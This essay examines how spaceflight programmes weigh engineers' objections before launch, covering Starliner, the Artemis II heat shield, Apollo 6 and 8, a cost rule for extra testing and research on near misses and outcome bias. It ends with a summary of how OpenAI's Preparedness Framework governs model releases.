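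Managers sometimes press the objector's superior, as Chertok pressed Rauschenbach and as Marshall's managers pressed Thiokol's executives. The superior usually knows less about the doubtful part and has more to lose from a delay. If he gives way, his agreement does not make the thruster or the seal any more reliable.

Objectors can also be left out of the decision. Agadzhanov's telegram went out without three approvals, and Thiokol's managers made their final choice without their engineers. This can be reasonable, since requiring everyone to agree would let any analyst veto a launch. It is much more dangerous when the decision-maker never hears about the objection. Mishin knew in 1968 that some of his analysts wanted a delay, but in 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, did not know that Thiokol's engineers had wanted one.

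Punishment, such as the rebuke to Zvorykin or Mishin's threat to Colonel Kirillov a year earlier, probably does most of its harm at later launches. An analyst who has been punished once is likely to want stronger evidence before interrupting another countdown, and evidence found two hours before a launch is rarely strong.

### What NASA changed after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to create an independent engineering authority that would control the technical requirements, decide on every waiver and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually settled on technical authorities for engineering, safety and medicine. Their specialists work alongside a programme but are funded from outside it and report through their own chiefs to NASA's administrator.

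The programme manager still decides whether to accept a risk, but if the risk is to people, the technical authorities have to agree and the people exposed have to consent. An engineer who thinks a part is unsafe can therefore go to someone who will not be blamed for the delay.

NASA's management rules for spaceflight programmes also let anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong ask for a formal dissenting opinion. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, the points in dispute, and their reasons and recommendations. They present this document to the next level of management in both the programme and the technical authority. Whoever decides must record the decision and the reasons for it. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal to the next level up, and eventually to the administrator.

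Under a procedure like this in 1986, a Thiokol engineer could have taken the argument about the O-rings past Marshall with a single request. Managers would also gain less by pressuring one superior if the objector could appeal to another.

The appeal procedure has limits. A programme manager may go ahead "at risk" while an appeal is pending, provided the next technical authority up is told. An appeal also starts only if someone files it under their own name, against colleagues they will have to keep working with. That person needs enough data to make a case, and on a spacecraft that NASA did not design, much of that data belongs to a contractor.

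### Why did Starliner fly with a crew?

In June 2024, NASA launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. The astronauts had expected to be away for a week or two, but they spent 286 days in orbit and came home on a SpaceX capsule. In February 2025, NASA chartered an independent team to investigate the technical, organisational and cultural causes. The team finished its report that November, and NASA published it on 19 February 2026 with many of the technical passages blacked out (NASA, 2026).

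Starliner's thrusters had been a known problem for years. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that tests before the ship's first uncrewed flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. On that flight, in December 2019, a clock error made the ship fire its thrusters far too much, and ten of them failed. Before the second flight, 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut, and Boeing had to replace the service module. When the ship flew in May 2022, three more thrusters failed.

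The clock error could not explain the failures in 2022, although it had seemed a plausible cause of those in 2019 because thrusters that fire too much get hot. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, wrote that the investigations of both flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a problem as "an unexplained anomaly". He added that in some cases even the immediate cause was wrong (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

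NASA nevertheless accepted the risk of more thruster failures on the crewed flight. The investigators found that it did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and that this misrepresented how severe the danger was. Both earlier ships had lost thrusters and still landed safely, which may have made the problem look more manageable than it was.

The flight rationale for the helium leak was more careful. Starliner uses helium to push propellant to its thrusters. In May 2024, after calling off a launch attempt because of a valve on the rocket, engineers found helium leaking near one of the thrusters. Managers concluded that a single bad seal was responsible, but told reporters that the ship could cope with a leak a hundred times worse, or with four more leaks. This argument is sensible because it allows for a wrong diagnosis.

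The diagnosis was wrong by more than managers had allowed for. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module leaked during the mission, according to SpaceQ (2026). The investigators thought the most probable cause was that the oxidiser damaged the seal material, with poorly sized O-rings contributing. Every seal of that kind was therefore exposed to the same problem. The ship still had enough helium to get home, so the conclusion was correct despite the faulty reasoning behind it.

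Shortly before launch, engineers also discovered that the propulsion system did not meet a basic requirement that it be able to bring the ship out of orbit after any two failures. The flaw had been in the design since early development, and years of reviews had missed it. Finding it so late might have prompted someone to ask what else the reviews had missed.

There always seemed to be too little time for such questions. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. With a launch usually only months away, a long study of overheating thrusters would have looked impossible to fit in, although the programme turned out to have several years to do it. The investigators also counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts, which they said led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

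NASA had its own reasons to want the flight. It had hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 so that it could still reach the station if one company's spacecraft had a fault. SpaceX had been carrying crews since 2020. Roulette (2026) reported for Reuters that NASA officials were reluctant to challenge Boeing's interpretations because they worried that the company might leave the programme. Witnesses also described a belief that managers of the crew programme "could only succeed if Starliner launched".

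### "I stopped speaking up"

As Starliner approached the station, the failed thrusters meant it could not move forward and had poor control of its pitch and yaw. Controllers recovered four of the five, and it docked. The investigators thought continuing had been the right choice, because backing away could have made the thruster problems worse. After the docking, NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts should return in the same ship.

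The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. One said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed" (Spaceflight Now, *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight*, 2026). Another said that managers filtered out or dismissed people who were not "aligned with the desired outcome". This removed objectors from the decision without anyone having to exclude them from meetings, and it left no formal dissent for a higher official to read.

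Other interviewees described shouting. Meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend all of them in case one decided how the crew would come home. Technical teams said they did not have time to evaluate their data between meetings. It was unclear who had the final say, because the crew programme, the station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles. One official told the investigators that there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution". NASA had had a written process for resolving conflicts for well over a decade, but such a process is of little use if people do not know which manager to appeal against.

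Some interviewees also felt that NASA had to show the ship was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal of the burden of proof 38 years earlier.

People gave these accounts after they knew how the flight had gone, and most of the quotations in the press are about the arguments after docking, so they are weaker evidence of how managers treated objections before the launch. Isaacman, who presented the findings, had paid SpaceX for two private spaceflights and had long criticised Boeing, but the investigation began under one acting administrator and ended under another, before he took office.

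The doubters also won the argument that mattered most for the crew, over whether to fly them home on Starliner. In August 2024, after ground tests of the thrusters at White Sands, NASA decided to bring the spacecraft back empty. It helped that the doubters could propose a SpaceX capsule instead. The decision kept the astronauts in orbit for several extra months and embarrassed Boeing, but left nobody stranded.

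Starliner landed safely that September. During the descent, a thruster in the crew capsule failed, leaving only one that could control the capsule in the same direction. The investigators wrote that losing this one as well "would have resulted in a loss of crew" had anyone been on board. The astronauts probably would have been fine, as Boeing could have argued from the safe landing, but they would have had no backup for the remaining thruster.

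### Could the technical authorities have stopped it?

NASA's technical authorities existed throughout Starliner's development, but the flight still went ahead with a thruster problem that nobody understood. Isaacman blamed this partly on NASA's "limited-touch" approach to buying the ship. He said it had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify a spacecraft to carry people, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The investigators found that selective sharing of data had damaged trust between NASA and Boeing. Scientific American reported that staff outside the crew programme felt particularly excluded.

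Even an independent engineer may be unable to raise an informed objection about a programme's thrusters if the contractor or one of its suppliers holds the test data. On Starliner, some of the people whose job was to object did not know enough to do it well. This differs from the Columbia board's main worry, which was that engineers who knew of a danger could not get anyone to listen.

NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, see this as a continuing problem. Their 2025 report listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA. SpaceQ reported that the panel also warned that buying spaceflight as a service blurs responsibility for safety, while budget cuts were reducing NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960. In July 2026, NASA's inspector general attributed Starliner's problems to overconfidence, unrealistic schedules and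 NASA's limited knowledge of the spacecraft, according to Lenta.ru's *Отчет о Starliner указал на проблемы Boeing* (2026), which cites SpaceNews.

NASA's delay in classifying the flight also affected how objections were handled. The agency did not declare a mishap in 2024, and the crew programme at first investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said that an early declaration would have made it much clearer who should decide about the crew's return. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026. That category includes the loss of Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident costing more than $2 million. Isaacman stressed that he was not comparing Starliner with the Shuttle disasters.

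He said that Starliner should not have flown with a crew when it did (Wattles, 2026, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*). NASA will not put people on it again until engineers understand and correct the technical causes of the mishap and fully qualify the propulsion system. The agency plans another flight without a crew (CBS News, 2026, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*). NASA could have set the same conditions after the thruster failures of 2022.

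### The heat shield of Artemis II

NASA was meanwhile dealing with a damaged heat shield on Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts to the Moon. The shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that is supposed to char and wear away gradually as the capsule enters the atmosphere. Artemis I, the first Orion flight around the Moon, carried no crew. When the capsule returned in December 2022, pieces of charred Avcoat had broken away in 103 places. The inside had stayed cool, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe. But the shield had not worn away as its designers predicted, and the next flight, Artemis II, was to carry four people.

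Engineers spent much of the next two years looking for the cause. They heated samples of Avcoat in an arc jet, which imitates re-entry by blowing extremely hot gas over a material, and eventually reproduced the cracks. Artemis I had used a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then descends for good. Between the two dips, the surface cooled enough to slow the charring, but the Avcoat underneath was still hot and producing gas. Where the material was not porous enough to let the gas out, pressure built up and cracked it.

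By then, technicians had already attached the Artemis II shield to its capsule, and replacing it would have meant a long delay. In December 2024, NASA announced that it would fly the existing shield on a different path, with a shorter flight through the atmosphere so that the Avcoat would spend less time in the temperature range where the cracks had formed. NASA had answered its own engineers' worries with test evidence and then made it a condition that Orion not repeat the long skip.

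Charles Camarda, who researched heat shields at NASA before becoming an astronaut and flew on the first Shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia, argued that NASA could not reliably predict when Avcoat would crack, so it could not know that the new reentry path was safe. He saw the same faulty reasoning that had preceded the Shuttle accidents. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* quotes him saying the agency was "playing Russian roulette" with the crew.

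Camarda had left NASA, so managers could not rebuke him in front of his colleagues or pass him over for promotion. But he had no vote and no right to file a formal dissent. He could make himself heard only by speaking publicly, and NASA could have ignored him with little consequence.

Instead, in January 2026, a few weeks after taking office, Isaacman held a review at which critics could question the agency's heat-shield engineers about their data. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with doubts about the shield, came to accept the plan, but Camarda remained opposed. The engineers reportedly also presented tests suggesting that the structure beneath the Avcoat could protect the crew even if large pieces of the shield came off. That evidence was especially useful because it did not depend on predicting the cracks, so the crew might survive even if Camarda was right that nobody fully understood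 the cracking.

Olivas's change of mind shows that the evidence could persuade someone who had started out sceptical and had no programme to protect. Thiokol's managers, by contrast, had reversed themselves in half an hour without any new data. His change of mind does not prove that the shield was safe, since he could have been mistaken.

At the Flight Readiness Review on 12 March, every organisation polled "go". A unanimous poll alone doesn't show whether the engineers' doubts have been answered or people have learned to keep quiet, as some of the Starliner staff had. For Artemis II, the January review makes it more likely that the doubts had been answered, because NASA had heard the best-known objections in detail and had to respond to them. But the most determined objector was not among the people polled.

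### What does a safe return show?

Artemis II splashed down off San Diego on 10 April 2026 with its crew unharmed. Divers photographed the heat shield under water shortly afterwards, and NASA (2026) reported that much less material had broken away than on Artemis I. Isaacman said at first that it was too early to draw conclusions, though he expected the photographs to show a stark difference, according to WPTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online*. Engineers later examined the shield in detail and found nine places where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

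The crew's survival is by itself only weak evidence about whether Camarda was right. In a literal game of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, a player survives the first round five times out of six. Suppose someone thought before the flight that the chance of disaster was equally likely to be one in six or one in 100. After a safe return, they should still give the one in six figure about a 46 per cent chance of being correct. Camarda was using a figure of speech, not making an estimate, but the same arithmetic applies to any warning of a danger that would probably not strike on a single flight.

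The condition of the shield is much better evidence than the crew's safe return. NASA had predicted that a shorter path would reduce the cracking. If the engineers had misunderstood the cause, the shield might well have come back with a hundred holes again, even with the crew unharmed. It came back with nine, which strongly supports NASA's explanation and weakens Camarda's claim that the agency did not understand the material well enough to fly.

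NASA goes further and describes the result as "proving the effectiveness of the trajectory modification". That is a little too strong after one flight on each path, especially since the two flights used different shields. The nine spots also mean the new path reduced the cracking without stopping it. Engineers began sampling and X-raying the shield in August 2026 and are still comparing how much Avcoat wore away with their predictions.

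A good result also doesn't show whether the decision was reasonable when NASA made it, because nobody had the shield from Artemis II to inspect in March. It is fair to compare only what Camarda and NASA's engineers each knew before the launch. NASA had reproduced the cracks on the ground, changed the path to avoid them and tested what would happen if the shield came apart. Zvorykin's critics in 1968 had done nothing comparable. Their docking succeeded too, but they were lucky with the weak thrusters, since nobody had found out what was wrong with them.

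If commissions count every safe return against whoever objected, they will gradually lose the people who warn them about unlikely disasters. To judge how good its objectors are, a commission has to examine the hardware afterwards, as NASA did with the shield and Legostayev wanted to do with the firing units.

NASA has changed the Avcoat for the next capsule, Artemis III, so that gas can escape more evenly. Artemis III is due to fly in 2027, but only to low Earth orbit. It will return much more slowly than a capsule coming back from the Moon, so even a perfect landing will reveal little about how the new shield performs on a lunar return. Under the current plan, the shield's first test on a lunar return will be Artemis IV in 2028, with astronauts on board.

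## When is it reasonable to launch with a failure unresolved?

Vasily Mishin could have flown one more Soyuz without a crew before he launched Komarov, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day to launch Challenger. Waiting would have been better both times, but it is not always better, because another test takes time and money and may miss the fault. A commission has to weigh that time and money against the loss that the test might prevent.

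### A rule for one more test

Suppose engineers suspect a flaw in a spacecraft. Let p be the chance that the flaw exists and will destroy the mission if nobody repairs it, and let s be the chance that one more test would find it. Losing the mission costs L, repairing the flaw costs R, and the delay for the test costs D, all in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

If the commission launches now, its expected loss is p × L. If it tests first, it pays D in any case. With probability p × s, the test finds the flaw and the commission also pays R for the repair. With probability p × (1 − s), the flaw is there but the test misses it, and the commission loses the mission anyway. The expected cost of testing first is therefore:

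D + p × s × R + p × (1 − s) × L

Testing first is better when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × s × (L − R) > D

Suppose a mission is worth 1,000, a repair costs 50, a delay costs 20 and a test has an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Launching now and testing first have the same expected loss when p, the probability of a flaw that would destroy the mission, is 20 divided by 760, or about 2.6 per cent. Someone who puts p at 2 per cent would rather launch, expecting to lose 20 instead of 24.8, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent would rather test first, expecting to lose 32 instead of 50.

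They may agree about everything except p, and neither is reckless or timid. A few tests can't settle the disagreement, because a part that fails 2 per cent of the time and one that fails 5 per cent would each probably pass ten tests in a row.

The quality of the test matters as much as the size of the danger. If the test has only a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the break-even p rises to 10.5 per cent. Four drop tests had missed the defect in Komarov's parachute system, so a fifth was probably worth less than it would have seemed. False alarms also raise the break-even p. If one test in ten wrongly indicates a flaw, and the commission pays for a needless repair each time, the figure in the first example goes up to about 3.3 per cent.

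The rule also sets a better burden of proof. Under it, Thiokol's engineers needed to show only that the chance of O-ring failure was above the break-even figure, not that the O-rings would fail. Because waiting meant a short delay and launching put a crew of seven at risk, that figure would have been far below the 13 per cent chance of failure that statisticians later estimated.

### What the rule leaves out

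The rule uses a single loss, L, but the people who decide rarely bear all of it. Suppose that a manager, who is not on board, would lose only 200 from a failure but would still lose 20 from a delay. With the other figures unchanged, his break-even p is about 17 per cent, more than six times as high as before. He could do the arithmetic honestly and still launch at a risk that the crew would refuse. An engineer who will be blamed for an accident but gets no credit for a launch on time may instead never want to stop testing. NASA partly addresses this problem by requiring the people exposed to a risk to consent to it, though they can only consent to the risk that someone has described to them.

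A commission that would accept no risk to life for any saving of time could never launch a crew. Any commission that does launch one therefore puts a limit on L, with the crew's lives included, even if nobody writes the number down. Some people will object to including lives in L, and the objection is fair.

The rule also covers only the flaw that someone already suspects. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a second fatal flaw that nobody has imagined, and a full test flight would reveal it half the time. The flight would prevent an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 950, or nearly 24, which is more than the loss from the delay. It would be worth flying even if the suspected flaw were harmless. A bench test of one valve lacks this benefit because it can find only faults in that valve. The chance of finding an unsuspected flaw was the best argument for another automatic Soyuz flight in 1967.

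Finally, the rule accounts only for whether a flight succeeds or fails. A flight also produces information, sometimes information that no ground test can provide, and this can be a good reason to launch early.

### How much do earlier successes prove?

Managers often base their estimate of p on past flights. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. If the true loss rate was q, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − q)²⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 12 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, 24 safe flights are therefore compatible with any loss rate up to about one in eight. Dividing three by the number of safe flights approximates this upper limit.

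A longer flight record strengthens the case for launching only slowly. Before the Columbia accident, the fuel tank project argued that foam had not endangered a Shuttle in 112 flights. Even taken at face value, that record is compatible with a loss rate of up to 2.6 per cent, the break-even figure in the example above. A programme would need more than a hundred flights without a loss to justify launching on its record alone, and few crewed rockets fly that often.

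Past success is still some evidence of safety. Suppose someone initially thinks a vehicle's loss rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent, an average of 5.5 per cent. After 24 safe flights, they should put the chance of the higher rate at about 9 per cent and the chance of a loss on the next flight at 1.8 per cent. With the costs in the example, this person would reasonably have switched from waiting to launching.

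But the calculation is valid only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's final flight did not, because no Shuttle had launched in such cold. A count of safe flights also gives a flight with badly eroded O-rings the same weight as one with perfect O-rings.

### Why near misses reassure people

A flight that survives only by luck is a near miss, and it should worry the people who planned it. To test whether it does, Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

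In a second set of experiments, participants ran a simulated rover from day to day and could consult estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Those who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose riskier options than those who did not.

This reaction could have been sensible, because people who do not know how dangerous something is can learn from surviving it, as the person who watched 24 safe flights did. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation but concluded that participants had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability, and instead felt safer at much the same odds. If managers react in this way, showing them the correct probability will not be enough.

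The effect also appears outside spaceflight and among experts. In experiments that the same researchers published with Matthew Cronin in 2011, people decided whether to insure a house against floods and whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that the public and risk experts alike bought less insurance if they had escaped an earlier flood by chance, and were less willing to evacuate. The insurance study had about 100 participants, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). Some heard nothing about earlier storms, some heard of one near miss the year before, and some heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons.

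A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. An engineer could therefore get very different responses to the same O-ring erosion by reporting that the seal held or that the erosion had gone a third of the way to failure.

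These experiments used invented situations, and the participants had far less at stake than a launch director does, so real behaviour may be less simple. PreventionWeb describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after people there had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions. Bertha was more a false alarm than a lucky escape, so the study does not directly contradict the experiments, but it is a reason not to assume the effect is equally strong everywhere.

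Some evidence also comes from real missions, in a study of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed flights from 1989 to 2010. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. The researchers could not assign leaders to missions at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Still, the study suggests that managers can help their organisations recognise near misses.

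### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Near misses look like successes partly because people judge decisions by their results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one, a physician operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. The man recovers in one version of the case and dies in another. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

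Across all matched pairs of cases, the students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent and the failed version higher in 9 per cent. They rated the two versions equally in the rest, sometimes because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

Twenty students from one university are a small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a much larger gap than in 1988. The researchers used only this case, which may partly explain the size of the effect. Every participant was told the outcome, so the result doesn't show whether success raises people's opinion of a decision or failure lowers it.

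Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they too rated successful decisions higher, by 1.71 to 0.96. Most of the others thought it right to consider the outcome, and outside the experiment they would often have good reason to. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a bad result is fair evidence against a decision when nobody else knows what the decision-maker knew. An accident is therefore a reason to look for things the commission ignored. But it is unfair to count the result once investigators can see from the commission's papers what its members knew.

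Baron and Hershey also observe that people don't usually hold inquiries into decisions that turned out well. Historians of spaceflight therefore know far more about the arguments before Challenger's final launch than about those before the 24 earlier shuttle flights, all of which returned safely. Some of the decisions to launch those flights may have been just as bad.

### When the launch is the test

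Sometimes the best way to find out whether a rocket works is to launch it. This makes sense when the rocket carries no crew, is cheap to replace, and sends back enough data for engineers to find the cause of a failure. In the earlier example, if losing an uncrewed ship costs 200 instead of 1,000, the break-even p is about 17 per cent. The selfish manager had the same figure, but here it is legitimate because no further loss falls on anyone else.

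An uncrewed launch can still endanger people. SpaceX has developed its Starship rocket largely by flying uncrewed prototypes that it could accept losing, but debris from one of them fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands in January 2025.

Data matter because engineers learn very little from losing a rocket if nobody can explain the failure. A launch that fails early also leaves the later steps untested, as happened in December 2004 when an American missile interceptor never left the ground.

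NASA's Moon programme used a version of this approach with an expensive rocket, the three-stage Saturn V. Wernher von Braun's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center had planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages, then add one working stage at a time. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed programmes, told them to use all-up testing, which meant flying all three working stages and a spacecraft together from the first launch.

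Suppose each stage works nine times in ten. The first all-up flight then has an 81 per cent chance of getting through the first two stages and testing the third, whereas a stage-by-stage programme would not try the third stage until its third flight at the earliest. All-up testing also shows how the stages affect one another, which tests with dummy stages cannot do. But a failure early in the flight destroys expensive upper stages before anyone learns anything about them.

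The method therefore depends on engineers finding most faults on the ground before launch. NASA fired each Saturn V stage on a test stand before flying it. The builders of the Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket never fired its complete first stage on the ground.

The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4, succeeded in November 1967 without a crew. Days earlier, according to NASA, Mueller had issued a plan for two more uncrewed Saturn V flights before astronauts flew on the fourth.

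### What went wrong on Apollo 6

The second Saturn V launched on 4 April 1968 as Apollo 6. Its first stage began to vibrate along its length, a problem engineers call pogo. Pressure changes in the propellant lines make the engines' thrust rise and fall, which shakes the rocket and changes the pressure again. Later, two of the second stage's five engines shut down early. The third stage reached orbit, but its engine failed to restart to send the spacecraft towards a simulated Moon. Panels around the lunar module compartment were also damaged.

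Mueller later admitted that Apollo 6 "will have to be defined as a failure", according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Von Braun thought a crew would probably have survived the flight, but said nobody could go to the Moon with three engines out.

More than 1,000 engineers from government and industry worked on the pogo problem and found that two of the first stage's five engines had accidentally been tuned to the same frequency, which made the vibration worse. The remedy was to tune the engines differently and put helium into cavities in the liquid-oxygen lines to act as a shock absorber. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, Rocketdyne, which made the engines, started test firings in late May and injected helium into the oxygen lines in the first six. Engineers checked their mathematical models against further tests, then fired complete first stages with the new equipment.

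The engine failures were harder to explain. Flight data showed a hydrogen leak in one of the second-stage engines 70 seconds after ignition. The leak came from a thin fuel line to the igniter, and the line eventually broke. When the pressure in that engine fell, a sensor triggered a shutdown command, but someone had crossed the wires, so the command also stopped a healthy engine. The third-stage engine had failed to restart because its igniter line had the same defect.

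These lines had passed their ground tests. Each had small flexible sections, called bellows, to absorb vibration. On the ground, moisture from the air froze onto the cold bellows and stopped them from shaking too much. There is no air in space to form ice, so the bellows vibrated until they cracked, as Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* explains. Engineers could have kept repeating the ordinary ground test without finding the fault, so in the terms of the rule, s was close to zero until they learned from a flight what to look for.

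Rocketdyne then tested eight of the lines in a vacuum chamber. NASA reports that all eight broke, each in the bellows. The chamber may have been harsher than the flight, because only two of the six engines of this type on Apollo 6 had failed for this reason. That made it a better test, because if the old design nearly always broke in the chamber, a new design that survived there almost certainly didn't have the fault. Engineers replaced the bellows with bends in the tubing and tested the new lines in a vacuum too.

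They traced the damaged panels to moisture trapped inside, which had expanded as the rocket heated up, and drilled holes to let it out.

### Why NASA put a crew on the next one

NASA decided to put a crew on the third Saturn V before much of this work was done. The Apollo programme director, Samuel Phillips, recommended it on 24 April 1968, 20 days after Apollo 6. He believed that engineers understood the problems well enough to fix them in time. NASA's administrator, James Webb, agreed three days later.

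This looks a lot like the decision to launch Komarov. In both cases, the last test flight had gone badly, engineers had repairs in mind, and managers cancelled the next uncrewed flight. But Webb's approval was conditional. If engineers could not solve the rocket's problems in time, the third Saturn V would fly uncrewed with a dummy spacecraft NASA already had. The Soviet commission had required only that the repairs be finished. NASA also had engineers reproduce the failures and test the repairs.

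Phillips and Mueller accepted the solution to pogo on 15 July, according to NASA. In August, engineers in Mississippi successfully fired a first stage with the pogo equipment and a second stage with the new fuel lines. These tests gave NASA its first good evidence that the repairs worked.

The case for putting a crew on the Saturn V depended entirely on engineers having correctly identified what caused the failures. With only one good flight and one bad one, the rocket's true failure rate could have been anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent.

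President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon before 1970 and competition with the Soviet Union both gave NASA reason to avoid delay. In December 1967, an American satellite photographed an N1 on its launch pad. It was a mock-up for training ground crews, but this wasn't visible in the pictures, which suggested that the Soviets were close to a test flight. In fact, NASA was many months ahead. Webb saw this intelligence, and it influenced several of his decisions over the following months. He was right that the Soviets were seriously trying to reach the Moon, but he probably overestimated the consequences of a delay.

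The lunar module then fell behind schedule. In August 1968, NASA managers proposed sending the third Saturn V to the Moon without it, on the flight now called Apollo 8. NASA began preparing but did not commit until after Apollo 7, the first crewed Apollo flight, had tested the command module in Earth orbit in October. Meanwhile, an uncrewed Soviet ship, Zond 5, had flown around the Moon and returned. NASA announced the lunar flight on 12 November.

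Apollo 8 launched on 21 December with Frank Borman, James Lovell and William Anders. Controllers could still decide in stages how far to proceed. The crew first went into Earth orbit, where they could stay if the third stage failed to restart, as it had on Apollo 6. Their path to the Moon would have swung them back to Earth without a major engine burn. They fired the spacecraft's main engine briefly on the way, so they knew it worked before they used it to enter lunar orbit. They circled the Moon ten times and returned safely on 27 December.

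Apollo 8 is the best case for launching after failed tests, but its success should count for little in judging the decision to fly. Putting a crew on the Saturn V was reasonable given what NASA knew. Engineers could explain the earlier failures, had reproduced the worst of them on the ground, and had tested the repairs. If one of those faults had recurred anyway, the crew would probably have survived.

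The decision to have Apollo 8 orbit the Moon is harder to defend. To come home, the crew needed their one main engine to fire again, and without a lunar module they had no backup. In April 1970, despite the repairs, pogo shut down a second-stage engine on Apollo 13, and two days later an oxygen tank exploded in the spacecraft. The astronauts lived because they could use the lunar module's engine, oxygen and power, but the same explosion on Apollo 8 would have killed the crew.

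If a third uncrewed Saturn V flight had carried only a dummy spacecraft, as planned, it would not have tested for an exploding oxygen tank. Keeping Apollo 8 in Earth orbit would have reduced the danger much more, because a crew there can be home in hours. NASA landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline, so it might have had time for the safer flight. Nobody could have been sure of that in November 1968, when no crew had yet flown a lunar module.

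## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and by what rules?

The companies that build the most capable AI models approve their own releases under rules they wrote and can change, and they don't need any American official's agreement. By contrast, James Webb, who agreed to put a crew on the third Saturn V, ran a government agency and answered to the president and Congress.

Their reviewers also look for dangerous abilities. Unlike a spacecraft valve, which is dangerous when it works badly, an AI model can be dangerous because it does something well, such as planning a cyberattack or growing a pathogen. A high score on some tests is therefore a cause for concern. If a model has such an ability, the reviewers have to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. These may include training the model to refuse harmful requests or adding software that blocks them.

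### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set out its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The framework covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up the development of AI itself. It concerns only severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

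Each of these abilities has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or if it could run the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that could plausibly cross a threshold, and it decides in advance which scores would suggest danger. Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after it is finished.

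The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. For a model that reaches the High threshold, the group also needs a report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. It then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

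The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether to release a model. They also appoint the advisory group's members and chair. They can release a model against the group's recommendation, and can decide without the group so that it cannot "filibuster" a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, but only the board has the formal power to reverse it.

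### What happens at Critical

The 2025 rules are strictest for a Critical model. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified the safeguards and security such a model would need, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

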